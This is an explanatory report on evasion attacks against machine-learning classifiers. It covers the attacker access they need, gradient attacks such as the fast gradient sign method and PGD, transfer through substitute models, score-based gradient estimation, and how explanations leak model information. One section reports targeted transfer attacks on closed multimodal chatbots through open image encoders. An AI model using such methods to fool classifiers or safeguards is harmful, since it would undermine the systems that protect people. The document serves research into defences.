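# What access an evasion attack needs, and how explanations and other model outputs reduce it

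## Evasion attacks and the kinds of access they draw on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes: emails into spam and legitimate mail, files into malicious and harmless ones, photographs by the object they show. A machine-learning classifier takes its rule from examples during a training phase and then applies that rule to new inputs. An evasion attack happens after training. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes an input so that the model gives the wrong output for it. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, and the model that the attacker wants to fool is the target model. (Attacks that tamper with the training data go under the name of poisoning and are a separate subject.)

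Spammers were early users of evasion attacks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe how spammers misspelled the words that filters look for, padded their messages with harmless words and, from 2005, moved the text into an attached image. Later cases involve fraud. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, in which people used masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. It also reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain.

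The difficulty of such an attack depends largely on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) can calculate which change will work, while one who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" has to find one by trial and error. Many attackers have something between these two levels of access, with confidence scores, a similar model of their own, or a service's explanations of its decisions.

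### What counts as an evasion attack

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a genre of survey in computer security), give a definition that fits the attacks they collected. Let f be the classifier, x an input, c(x) its true class and δ the change that the attacker adds. Then the attack succeeds when

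- f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), if it is untargeted, so that any wrong class will do;
- f(x + δ) = ŷ, if it is targeted, where ŷ is a class the attacker picked beforehand.

In both versions, the size of the change may not exceed a budget ε, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the two versions are the same.

The subscript p indicates how size is measured. The ℓ2 size is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single feature, and the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the typical ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack on an image as a slight shift of all the pixels, which looks like faint blurring. They describe the typical ℓ1 attack as a large shift of a few pixels, which looks like salt and pepper.

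The definition assumes, as Suya and colleagues state explicitly, that c(x + δ) = c(x), meaning that the change does not alter the right answer. Redrawing a handwritten 3 as a 7 violates this assumption because the right answer is now 7. The budget is meant to rule out such changes. For images, a small ε is a tolerable stand-in for "a person would not notice", but for other inputs it is a poor one. Malware must still work after the change, and an email must still sell the product, so researchers in those fields restrict which changes are possible or assign each change a penalty.

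An attacker can also use the budget ε in two ways. One is to look for the smallest change that moves the input across the model's decision boundary, the border between the inputs it puts in one class and those it puts in another. The other is to use all of ε to push the input as far into the wrong class as possible. Demontis and colleagues prefer the second, because an adversarial example that one model misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to fool a different model too. An attacker who knows less about the boundary's exact position therefore has more reason to push the input well past it.

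### A filter with three features

A very small classifier makes the different kinds of access comparable. It computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1,

and flags the input when the score is positive. (Here f stands for the score, and the sign of the score gives the class.) The attacker's input is x = (1, 0.5, 1). Its score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the filter flags it, and the attacker wants a nearby input with a score below zero.

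Lowering the first feature by 0.6 is enough, giving the input (0.4, 0.5, 1) and a score of −0.2. This change has size 0.6 in all three measures because only one feature moves. The attacker can instead move every feature by 0.3, lowering the first and third and raising the second, which gives (0.7, 0.8, 0.7) and a score of −0.05. The ℓ∞ size is then 0.3 and the ℓ2 size about 0.52, but the ℓ1 size rises to 0.9. Which change counts as smaller depends on which measure best reflects the attacker's constraints.

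Either way, the attacker had to know that the first feature has the largest weight or that the second affects the score in the opposite direction from the others. Lowering all three features by 0.3 would have reduced the score only to 0.55. An attacker can learn this by trial and error when there are three features, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, has 3,072, and the effort starts to matter. High dimension also helps the attacker, though, because many individually invisible changes add up to a large total change. Changing each of the 3,072 features by 0.01 gives a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 but an ℓ2 size of about 0.55.

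### From experiments on spam filters to gradients

Accounts differ on when the subject began. Biggio and Roli date it from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published work on spam filters, and complain that many papers date it from 2014, when adversarial examples against deep networks drew wide attention. NIST also lists a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed an attacker who knows the classifier perfectly. The important step for the question of access was *Adversarial Learning*, in which Lowd and Meek (2005) called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do by experiment alone.

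Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can then query the filter by sending other messages and seeing whether they pass. A cost function measures how much each change hurts the attacker. Deleting the product's name from an advertisement, for example, has a high cost. The attacker must find a passing message with as low a cost as possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Lowd and Meek stressed that this is easier than learning the classifier. For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. When features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But if every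 change has the same cost, the attacker can still find a passing message at no more than twice the minimum cost, without fully learning the filter.

Lowd and Meek then tried this on two linear spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to add or remove, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the messages came within 17 per cent of the optimal cost. The medians make the attack look slightly better than it was, because they exclude the runs (16.3 per cent for one filter, 27.6 per cent for the other) in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's decision. However, Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and said that domain knowledge would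 reduce the number of queries considerably. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, by Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, later extended the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes occupies a convex region. The attacker could again get near the optimum without reconstructing the boundary.

The other line of work starts from the attacker's knowledge instead of experiment. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; the year is that of the online copy, but the work dates from 2013) treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the classifier's score g(x) while staying within a distance d_max of the original input. They solved it by following the input gradient, the vector of rates at which the model's output changes with each input feature. For a linear classifier, this vector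 is w at every input. They compared an attacker with perfect knowledge, who knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model itself, with one who has limited knowledge and knows only the features and the type of classifier, not the trained model or its training data. The attacker with limited knowledge collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it (many papers call this a "surrogate") and attacks the substitute in the hope that the result will also fool the target. An attack that does so is said to transfer.

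The test case was a detector for malicious PDF files that counts their keywords. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking it, so the attacker could only add them. An attacker with perfect knowledge of a linear classifier could almost always get a malicious file past it by adding five to ten keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well using a substitute classifier trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on.

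In that experiment, the limited-knowledge attacker used query access to have the target label those 100 files. But Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the files' true labels, because the target classified almost all of them correctly. The queries therefore added almost nothing, and the attack depended on data from the right source and knowledge of which keywords the detector counts. Neural networks resisted the plain gradient attack even when the attacker knew everything, because their score was so flat around most malicious files that the gradient was close to zero and gave no direction. The attack began to work only after the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, which requires examples of legitimate files. Knowledge of the model, query access and data are separate resources, and an attacker may lack any one of them.

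### Why "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse

The usual terms for an attacker's level of access are white-box, black-box and sometimes grey-box. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with "full knowledge about the ML system", including training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all", but may have query access. Grey-box covers all other cases.

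NIST classifies an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data as grey-box. Yet that attacker can compute all of the model's gradients, and the missing training data hardly matter for evasion. NIST's own section on white-box evasion mentions only architecture and parameters. This report uses that narrower sense, in which white-box access means knowing the architecture and parameters and so being able to compute gradients. Black-box access means not knowing the parameters and having at most what the interface returns.

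The term "black-box" is even more ambiguous. In NIST's account of black-box evasion, the attacker queries the target and observes its predictions, whereas in Demontis and colleagues' paper the attacker cannot query the target and works entirely on a substitute. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and Demontis and colleagues call their version without queries the most realistic. Readers can infer very little about one setting from a success rate measured in the other, and they cannot tell from the label "black-box" alone which one a paper has tested.

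Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier of animals knows that its features are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. In malware detection, such background knowledge can determine whether an attack works. Some detectors run a program and watch its behaviour, so inserting code that never executes is useless against them, and the attacker has to know at least which kind of detector the target is. Biggio and Roli therefore split knowledge into four parts (training data, feature set, learning algorithm, trained parameters) and let the attacker know each one fully, approximately or by guesswork. This is a real improvement, but it describes what the attacker already knows and is vague about what the target returns.

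### Four dimensions of access

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from papers published between 2014 and 2023. They sorted the attacks along four dimensions, based on what each one assumes about the attacker.

| Dimension | Settings, from least to most favourable for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Queries to the target before the final attempt | none; interactive |
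| What each query returns | the predicted label; confidence scores for the top k classes; scores for all classes |
| Quality of the attacker's own data | no overlap with the distribution of the target's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of the attacker's own data | too little to train a useful model; enough |

An attacker may be unable to query the model, for example when writing malware for a victim whose detector they cannot reach. Attackers who can query the model have different amounts of access, since providers charge for queries and limit their rate, and a long series of odd inputs may raise suspicion. Attackers have the most interactive access when the model runs on their own machine inside a secure enclave, hardware that runs the model but keeps its parameters unreadable, because they can then query it without limit.

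Evasion attacks also differ in what they need a query to return. Score-based attacks use the confidence values that come with a prediction. Label-only attacks, also called hard-label or decision-based attacks, use only the predicted class. The top-k setting lies between these, with each query returning results for only the k highest-ranked labels. It is common in practice. Google's image-labelling service, for example, draws on tens of thousands of labels, and ordinary customers would have no use for a score for every one.

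Suya and colleagues define the quality of an attacker's data by whether its inputs and classes resemble those in the target's training data. They define quantity by whether the attacker has enough data to train a decent substitute model. An attacker who downloads a model trained on data very like the target's can benefit from that data without having any of it, so the survey classifies such attacks by the quality of the data used to train the downloaded model.

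The scheme allows 24 combinations of assumptions, and the survey found no attack for half of them. No attack in the collection works with plentiful data that match the target's data only partly or not at all, though Suya and colleagues think this may well be the most common real situation, because so many images are free to download. Only one attack was designed for top-k scores. To test whether this gap was due only to neglect, the researchers adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where the service returns a single confidence value with the top label. The adapted attack clearly beat the existing top-k attack but mostly lost to an attack that uses only the label.

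That result is a reason for caution when ranking kinds of access by how much information they give the attacker. Extra information cannot make the best possible attack worse, because the attacker can ignore it. But the best published attack may still be worse with more information, because nobody has tried very hard to find good attacks for many combinations of access. Any estimate of how much an output helps an attacker is therefore relative to known methods.

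### Explanations, and services that hide their weights

The feedback dimension in this scheme runs from a label to a full list of scores and stops. NIST's definition of query access likewise has the attacker receiving "labels or model confidences". Many services return more than that. They attach an explanation to the decision, so that customers can contest it or developers can find errors, and the common forms are these:

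- An input gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes a little.
- A feature attribution gives each feature a weight for its part in one particular decision; the next three items are ways of producing one.
- A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image, in the simplest case from the size of the input gradient at each pixel.
- LIME tries out many variations of the input, fits a simple model to the target's answers in that neighbourhood, and reports the simple model's weights.
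- SHAP divides the gap between this output and a baseline output among the features, by a rule from cooperative game theory.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision ("with an income 3,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan").

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy models or extract private data. It distinguishes model knowledge, which is what the attacker knows about the parameters, architecture and training data, from interface disclosure, which is what the deployed system returns. The two vary independently, so the older terms "black-box" and "white-box" can misdescribe such services. The survey's leading example is a study by Milli and colleagues of a service that keeps its parameters secret but returns the model's output and its input gradient for each query.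 "Black-box" understates what this attacker receives, and "white-box" wrongly implies that the attacker has seen the parameters.

The point has some force for evasion, because white-box attacks use the parameters to compute the gradient. An attacker who receives the gradient from the interface does not need to steal or imitate the model. How much this helps depends on the model. The three-feature filter has the same gradient at every input, so one response gives the direction for all of them, but a deep network's gradient at x describes the model only near x, so the attacker has to query the model again after each step.

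Turning off explanations does not always keep them from an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways an attacker can get an explanation. The service can return one in response to the attacker's own query. An attacker can also compute one from the target's ordinary predictions or from a substitute model, obtain a report that the service wrote for another customer, have the privileged access of a developer or auditor, or download a simplified global model that the owner has published.

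To say what an explanation adds, one has to compare the same attacker with it and without it. Oksuz and colleagues write this as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q),

where M measures how well the attack A does, o is the ordinary prediction, e the explanation, K the attacker's background knowledge and Q the query budget. The difference is the marginal leakage. Their survey leaves ordinary adversarial examples out, but the formula carries over without strain: M can be the share of inputs that evade the target within a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries that the attacker saves at a fixed success rate. The demand to hold everything else constant is stricter than it looks. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies bring in a new optimiser, query strategy or model architecture together with the explanation, and then the improvement may come from any of these.

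The three-feature filter keeps everything else constant by design. The attacker sends x = (1, 0.5, 1) once, and the weights never leave the server.

| The service returns | Response for x | Length of the response with 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| a label | flagged | one bit |
| a score | 1 | one number |
| the input gradient | (2, −1, 0.5) | 3,072 numbers |
| a counterfactual | (0.4, 0.5, 1), for example | 3,072 numbers |

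The gradient in the third row is w itself, which the operator was keeping on the server. The counterfactual in the last row is the first adversarial example from above, and the attacker did not have to search for it. Length alone is a poor guide to how useful an output is to the attacker. For example, a counterfactual that changes one feature of an image repeats 3,071 numbers that the attacker had just sent.

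## Attacks with the model in hand, and attacks through a substitute

An attacker who has the three-feature filter knows that w = (2, −1, 0.5). Without sending any queries, they can calculate the smallest change that lowers the score of x = (1, 0.5, 1) from 1 to 0. The answer depends on how the size of the change is measured.

| Measure | Best change | Its size | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.38, +0.19, −0.10) | 1/‖w‖₂ = 0.44 | move each feature in proportion to its weight |
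| ℓ∞ | (−0.29, +0.29, −0.29) | 1/‖w‖₁ = 0.29 | move every feature equally, using only the signs of the weights |
| ℓ1 | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 1/‖w‖∞ = 0.5 | move only the feature with the largest weight |

The ℓ∞ row is the easiest to check. Moving every feature by ε in the direction that reduces the score lowers it by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε, so the attacker needs an ε slightly larger than 1/3.5 to cross the boundary. Demontis and colleagues derive the same three rules for any classifier whose loss is roughly linear near the input, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer.

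### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the ℓ∞ rule into an attack on neural networks in 2014. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here y is the correct class, L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps the sign of each entry and drops its size. The attacker calculates one gradient and uses the whole budget in one step.

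In a linear classifier with 3,072 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, changing every feature by 0.01 in the direction those signs give shifts the score by 3.07. Changing every feature by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts it by about 0.055, because most of the changes cancel out. Knowing the gradient therefore multiplies the effect by about 55, the square root of the number of features, so the advantage grows with the size of the image. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces the sign method to this kind of reasoning: deep networks contain nonlinear parts but behave almost linearly in high dimensions. Although the attack is still widely used, the paper adds that researchers dispute whether this near-linearity is why adversarial examples exist, and that critics think the explanation fails for large changes.

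The sign method can fail when it moves the input far from x, because the gradient there may differ from the gradient at x. Suppose a model has two features, u and v, and flags an input when the score 1 − u − 0.4v + 2uv is positive. The attacker starts at (0, 0) and may move each feature by up to 1. The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, −0.4), so raising either feature lowers the score. The sign method raises both by 1 and arrives at (1, 1), where the score is 1.6, up from 1 at the start.

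Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π clips the result to within ε of the original input. With four steps of 0.25, the attack on the two-feature model first goes to (0.25, 0.25), where the score is 0.775. The gradient for v has changed sign there, so the attack starts lowering v while still raising u. It passes through (0.5, 0) and (0.75, −0.25) and ends at (1, −0.5), with scores of 0.5, −0.025 and −0.8. The attacker has needed four gradient calculations and still no queries to the target.

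PGD can also get stuck because it always moves in the direction that looks best locally. Demontis and colleagues therefore run their attack on nonlinear classifiers from two starting points: the original input, and a random example of the opposite class pulled back within the budget. Decision trees have no useful gradients because their output changes in jumps, so an attacker who has a tree must use another search method or attack a smooth substitute.

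### Why researchers test defences against white-box attackers

A defender wants to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *RobustBlack* that calculating this exactly is intractable in general. Testing with an attack gives an upper bound, since a better attack might have broken more inputs. A white-box attacker can do everything a weaker attacker can and more, so testing against one gives the tightest bound available, and the defender already has the parameters. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, ranks entries by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard white-box attack that needs no tuning.

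The defence that has held up best under such tests is adversarial training. At each step of training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model, usually with PGD, and trains the model to classify them correctly. Many early defences instead interfered with the gradient. Suppose, for example, that the owner of the three-feature filter rounds its score to +1 or −1. The gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack leaves the input unchanged, and a careless test would give the filter a perfect result. But the boundary has not moved, and the change (−0.29, +0.29, −0.29) still takes the input to it. The attacker only has to leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient.

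Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscation. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that such defences give a false sense of security, because an attacker who adapts to them can get around them. A white-box attack should fool the target at least as often as adversarial examples made on another model. If it doesn't, the white-box attack was a poor one, and its result is little evidence of robustness. Demontis and colleagues mention that this does happen with evasion attacks, and attribute it to the other model's smoother surface, on which the attacker finds better solutions.

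### Making the adversarial example on another model

An attacker who has neither the target's parameters nor any way to query it can still run all of these gradient attacks on a substitute model, which the attacker trains or downloads. The first input that the target receives is then the finished adversarial example. (Attackers who do have query access can combine the two approaches or train the substitute on the target's own responses, which later sections take up.)

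Early experiments showed that this can take little data. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the attacker is "blind" and has only a small set of labelled examples. With 100 labelled handwritten digits for training and 50 for validation, the attacker made a neural network output a chosen wrong digit in 66 per cent of cases by changing a tenth of the pixels, and in 78 per cent by changing a fifth. Changes this large are visible, and digits are an easy case. The researchers also attacked classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms. In general, untargeted attacks transferred better than targeted ones. For traffic signs, transfer to the Amazon classifier was fairly low. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that this was because the classifier was poor to begin with (it got only 73 per cent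 of clean images right), which also makes it hard to steer towards a particular wrong answer.

### What makes an example transfer

Demontis and colleagues give the clearest account of why some attacks transfer and others fail. Suppose that the attacker takes an ℓ2 step of size ε along the substitute's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂ · cos θ,

where ∇ₓL is the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. With white-box access the angle is zero and the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps.

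The three-feature filter shows how much error in the substitute's weights an attack can tolerate. If the substitute has weights (1, −1, 1), the proportions are quite wrong, but the cosine is 0.88 and the ℓ2 change needed rises only from 0.44 to 0.49. A sign attack needs no larger change, because all three signs are right. If the substitute's weights are (2, 1, 0.5), with only the second sign wrong, the cosine falls to 0.62 and the sign attack needs a change of 0.67 instead of 0.29.

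The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify. One is the size of the target's gradients, which reflects how vulnerable the target is, regardless of the substitute. The other is the alignment of the two gradients. The third factor is the complexity of the substitute. A complex model trained on a different sample of the same data will have bumps and dips in different places, so an attack on it tends to settle in a dip that the target does not share.

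They tested this on images of handwritten eights and nines. The target and the substitute each had 5,900 training images, with no overlap. The researchers trained a simpler, strongly regularised version and a more complex version of several kinds of classifier, then attacked each target through each substitute. The simpler targets were harder to fool than complex ones of the same kind, and the simpler substitutes produced examples that transferred better, although these examples needed larger changes. Simple substitutes trained on a fifth of the data, about 1,200 images, did about as well as those trained on all of it. Random forests, which have no gradients, were easily fooled by examples made on other models. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, above that threshold.

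The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, and no more than 30. Random forests resisted attacks much better there, because changing a few features is unlikely to affect all the trees. In both experiments, though, the attacker's data came from the same source as the target's. An attacker without access to the target also cannot measure the alignment beforehand. The alignment explains why an attack succeeded, but to plan one, the attacker has only rules of thumb, such as preferring simple substitutes.

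Zhang and colleagues list competing explanations, including that different models learn similar features or similar boundaries, or that the regions in which they err overlap. These partly describe the same thing, since two models with the same boundary near x will have aligned gradients there. A more troubling objection, from Djilani and colleagues, is that researchers tested most of these theories with simple attacks, large changes and undefended targets. But the alignment account does fit results across different kinds of network. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) includes a baseline attack that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time on the model it was built on, a common convolutional network called ResNet-50. The same examples fool a deeper network of the same family 58.1 per cent of the time, and a vision transformer, which processes images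 quite differently, only 9.4 per cent. For models that combine images and text, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) also treats the substitute's peculiarities as the obstacle and tries to remove them from the gradient.

### Robustly trained targets and substitutes

Transfer attacks do badly against adversarially trained targets. Djilani and colleagues ran ten transfer attacks and several query-based attacks on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The attacks could change each pixel's colour values by at most 4/255 of the full scale. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the strongest transfer attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, none of the transfer attacks reached 3 per cent, whereas AutoAttack, with white-box access,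 succeeded on 44 per cent of images. Against the most robust single model in the study, AutoAttack succeeded on 26 per cent and the best transfer attack on about 1 per cent.

So how much the parameters help an attacker depends heavily on the target. An attack on the undefended model through an ordinary substitute achieves most of the white-box success rate, whereas white-box access to the defended model multiplies the success rate by about fifteen. A defence that blends a robust model with an ordinary one is an exception that supports the alignment account. It came second on the leaderboard under AutoAttack, but did worse against several transfer attacks than older models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the ordinary half resembles the substitutes that attackers normally use.

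If alignment is the problem, the attacker might do better with a robust substitute, and several groups have downloaded or trained robust models for this purpose. Awad and colleagues trained models of 36 designs with a form of adversarial training that takes little computation. They attacked 16 targets through eight substitutes, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. Half of the targets and half of the substitutes were robustly trained, and the rest were ordinary models. The attack they chose follows integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the input. The figures are the targets' average accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower is better for the attacker.

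| Substitute | Robustly trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| robustly trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks built on the robust substitutes worked better against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, such as the head and legs of an ostrich instead of the texture of its feathers, and that an attack on those parts therefore works on all of them. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since their evidence is a handful of attribution maps.

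Djilani and colleagues agree with Awad and colleagues that a robust substitute helps against robust targets. Switching to one raised the success rate of one attack on a top-ranked transformer from 0.5 to 8.2 per cent. Against ordinary targets, however, they found the opposite, with the same attack's success rate falling from 49 to 18 per cent. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two groups mean different things by "robust" and allow changes of different sizes. Awad and colleagues trained their models to withstand changes of 2/255 and attacked with changes of up to 16/255. Even at 5/255, a white-box PGD attack cuts the accuracy of all of these models to below 13 per cent. They may be better understood as smooth models than as robust ones, and Demontis and colleagues recommend a smooth substitute. Djilani and colleagues used a much more robust substitute and a budget of 4/255.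 This explanation is an inference, because neither group varied the substitute's robustness and the attack budget separately.

Making an already robust substitute more robust seems to matter little for transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended classifiers of small images by their white-box robustness and reports no significant link between a substitute's rank and how well its examples transfer to the other defended models. The size of the budget deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many published transfer rates come from a budget four times as large as the one researchers use to rank defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes 16/255 with an untargeted goal as the common protocol for transfer attacks, while RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet.

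### From open models to commercial ones

All of these experiments use substitutes trained for the same task as the target, often on the same data. Someone attacking a commercial service seldom has such a model. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, cite a case in which an unsuitable substitute lowered the success rate by 40 per cent. To avoid this problem, they use CLIP, a freely available model trained on billions of captioned images. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into vectors, placing a picture's vector close to that of a phrase that describes it, so it can imitate a classifier for any written list of classes.

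The attacker names a target class in words and looks for one pattern of pixel changes that will push any photograph towards that class. The search compares the shift that the pattern causes in a photograph's vector with the direction from the photograph's own label to the target class's label. It also rescales, rotates and moves the images at random, so that the pattern does not depend on CLIP's peculiarities. The attacker has to know the target model's list of classes and needs a public set of images, which may differ from that model's training data. The best success rates that Xu and colleagues report, all without queries, are 85 per cent on ImageNet classifiers, 84 per cent on image search engines such as Google's and Baidu's, and 80 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The attack comes close to the case of plentiful but mismatched data that Suya and colleagues had found unexplored, although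 CLIP's training data are so broad that they probably overlap with most target models' data.

Chatbots that accept images may be especially exposed to this kind of attack, because they pass each picture through an image encoder before the language model, and many use CLIP or a similar encoder. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (multimodal large language models), use five open encoders together as substitutes. They alter a source photograph within 16/255 until the encoders represent it much like a different, target photograph, matching both the whole image and clusters of small patches. They also vary brightness and colour balance during the search. They then ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture, and count the attack as successful if another model, GPT-4o,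 judges the description similar enough to a description of the target photograph.

In August 2026 researchers tried the attack on five recent models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs for each. It succeeded on 81 per cent of pairs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 76 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and between 56 and 61 per cent with three versions of GPT-5.6, for an average of 67 per cent. The attacker needs only open models, ordinary photographs and a single graphics processor. A company that keeps its weights secret still cannot stop others from publishing a similar encoder.

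The comparison with older methods matters as much as the headline figure, because the attacker's access was the same in each case. On six slightly earlier commercial models, one older attack succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, another 35 per cent, the strongest rival 59 per cent and the new method 75 per cent. All four used the same substitutes, budget and number of steps. Researchers had regarded targeted transfer as the hard case for years, and it was hard with the older methods.

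The high rates also call for some caution. A description that shares the target's main subject can count as a success, which is a looser test than forcing one particular label. Jia and colleagues also chose several settings of their attack by trying them on the six earlier commercial models. Although the attack on each photograph used no feedback, an attacker with no access at all to the target model could not have tuned the settings this way. The five models from August were not used in that tuning, so their average of 67 per cent is the fairer estimate.

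Simple input filters help the defender only moderately. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, which were easier than the full set, the attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time with no filter, 80 per cent after JPEG compression and 59 per cent after the most effective filter, a neural network trained to clean images. The attacker in these tests had not prepared for any filter, but one who expected a filter could include it, or a smooth approximation of it, in the search.

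## Attacks through queries that return scores or labels

An attacker with no suitable substitute model can still learn about the target model by sending it inputs. The gradient attacks of the previous section need only the direction in which the model's score falls fastest, and every response contains some information about that direction. The number of queries needed to estimate that direction well enough depends on whether the service returns a score or only a label, how many features the input has, and how much larger the attacker's allowed change to the input is than the smallest change that would work.

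### Estimating a gradient from scores

The three-feature filter gives x = (1, 0.5, 1) a score of 1. Suppose the attacker raises the first feature by 1 and sends the result. The score is now 3, so the first weight is 2. Raising only the second feature by 1 gives a score of 0, and raising only the third by 1 gives 1.5, so the other weights are −1 and 0.5. The attacker has the whole gradient after four queries. With 3,072 features, the same procedure takes 3,073 queries.

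This is the finite-difference estimate. For feature i it is

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where eᵢ is the step that raises feature i by 1 and leaves the rest alone, and h is the size of the step. On a linear model any h gives the exact answer. On other models the attacker has to compromise. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, a step of 0.01 in the third feature changes the filter's score by only 0.005, and the attacker reads a weight of 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. But a large step runs into the model's curvature. The two-feature model from the previous section, 1 − u − 0.4v + 2uv, has a slope of −1.4 along the diagonal at (0, 0). A step of h in both features measures −1.4 + 2h, so a step of 1 gives +0.6, which has the wrong sign.

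The number of queries grows with the number of gradient steps and the number of features. Four steps of projected gradient descent on a 3,072-feature image require four gradients, which take 12,292 queries. A photograph at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so even one gradient takes more queries than most attackers could send.

Attackers therefore change all the features at once. Let u be a direction whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and let g be the true gradient. Two queries, at x and x + hu, give the slope along u, which is approximately g·u. The attacker's estimate of the gradient is then (g·u)u. Its i-th entry works out as

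gᵢ + uᵢ · (the sum of gⱼuⱼ over all the other features j).

The second part averages to zero over many random directions, so the estimate is right on average. In any one sample, though, this part adds the slopes of all the other features to entry i with random signs, and this noise grows with the number of features. Summed over all d entries, the average squared error is (d − 1)‖g‖² for one direction and (d − 1)‖g‖²/Q for the average of Q directions.

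On the filter, four directions happen to be enough for the noise to cancel completely:

| Direction u | Slope along u | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3.5 | (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2.5 | (2.5, −2.5, −2.5) |
| Average of the four | | (2, −1, 0.5) |

The second row alone would have misled the attacker about two of the three signs.

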